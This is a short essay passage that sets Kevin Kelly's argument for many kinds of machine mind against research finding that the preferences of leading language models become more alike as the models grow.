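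Kevin Kelly, the writer who had recorded Vinge's bluntest statement that the singularity is unknowable, doubted that there would be only one kind of machine mind to predict. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions and cannot be ranked on a single scale. Squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that does not make them more intelligent than people overall. He expected a "Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", with many unfamiliar kinds of mind, each better than people in some ways and worse in others.

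The uneven abilities of language models support part of Kelly's view. But he also thought that very human-like thinking would require something like living brain tissue, and that large AI systems on silicon would be unlike us. He did not foresee that silicon systems could acquire so much human-like behaviour from text. The leading models also lack the variety he expected. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more similar as the models grew, across different developers, probably because they learn from much the same data. If that continues, researchers who study one leading model will learn a good deal about its competitors, and an unexpected flaw in one could appear in most of the others.
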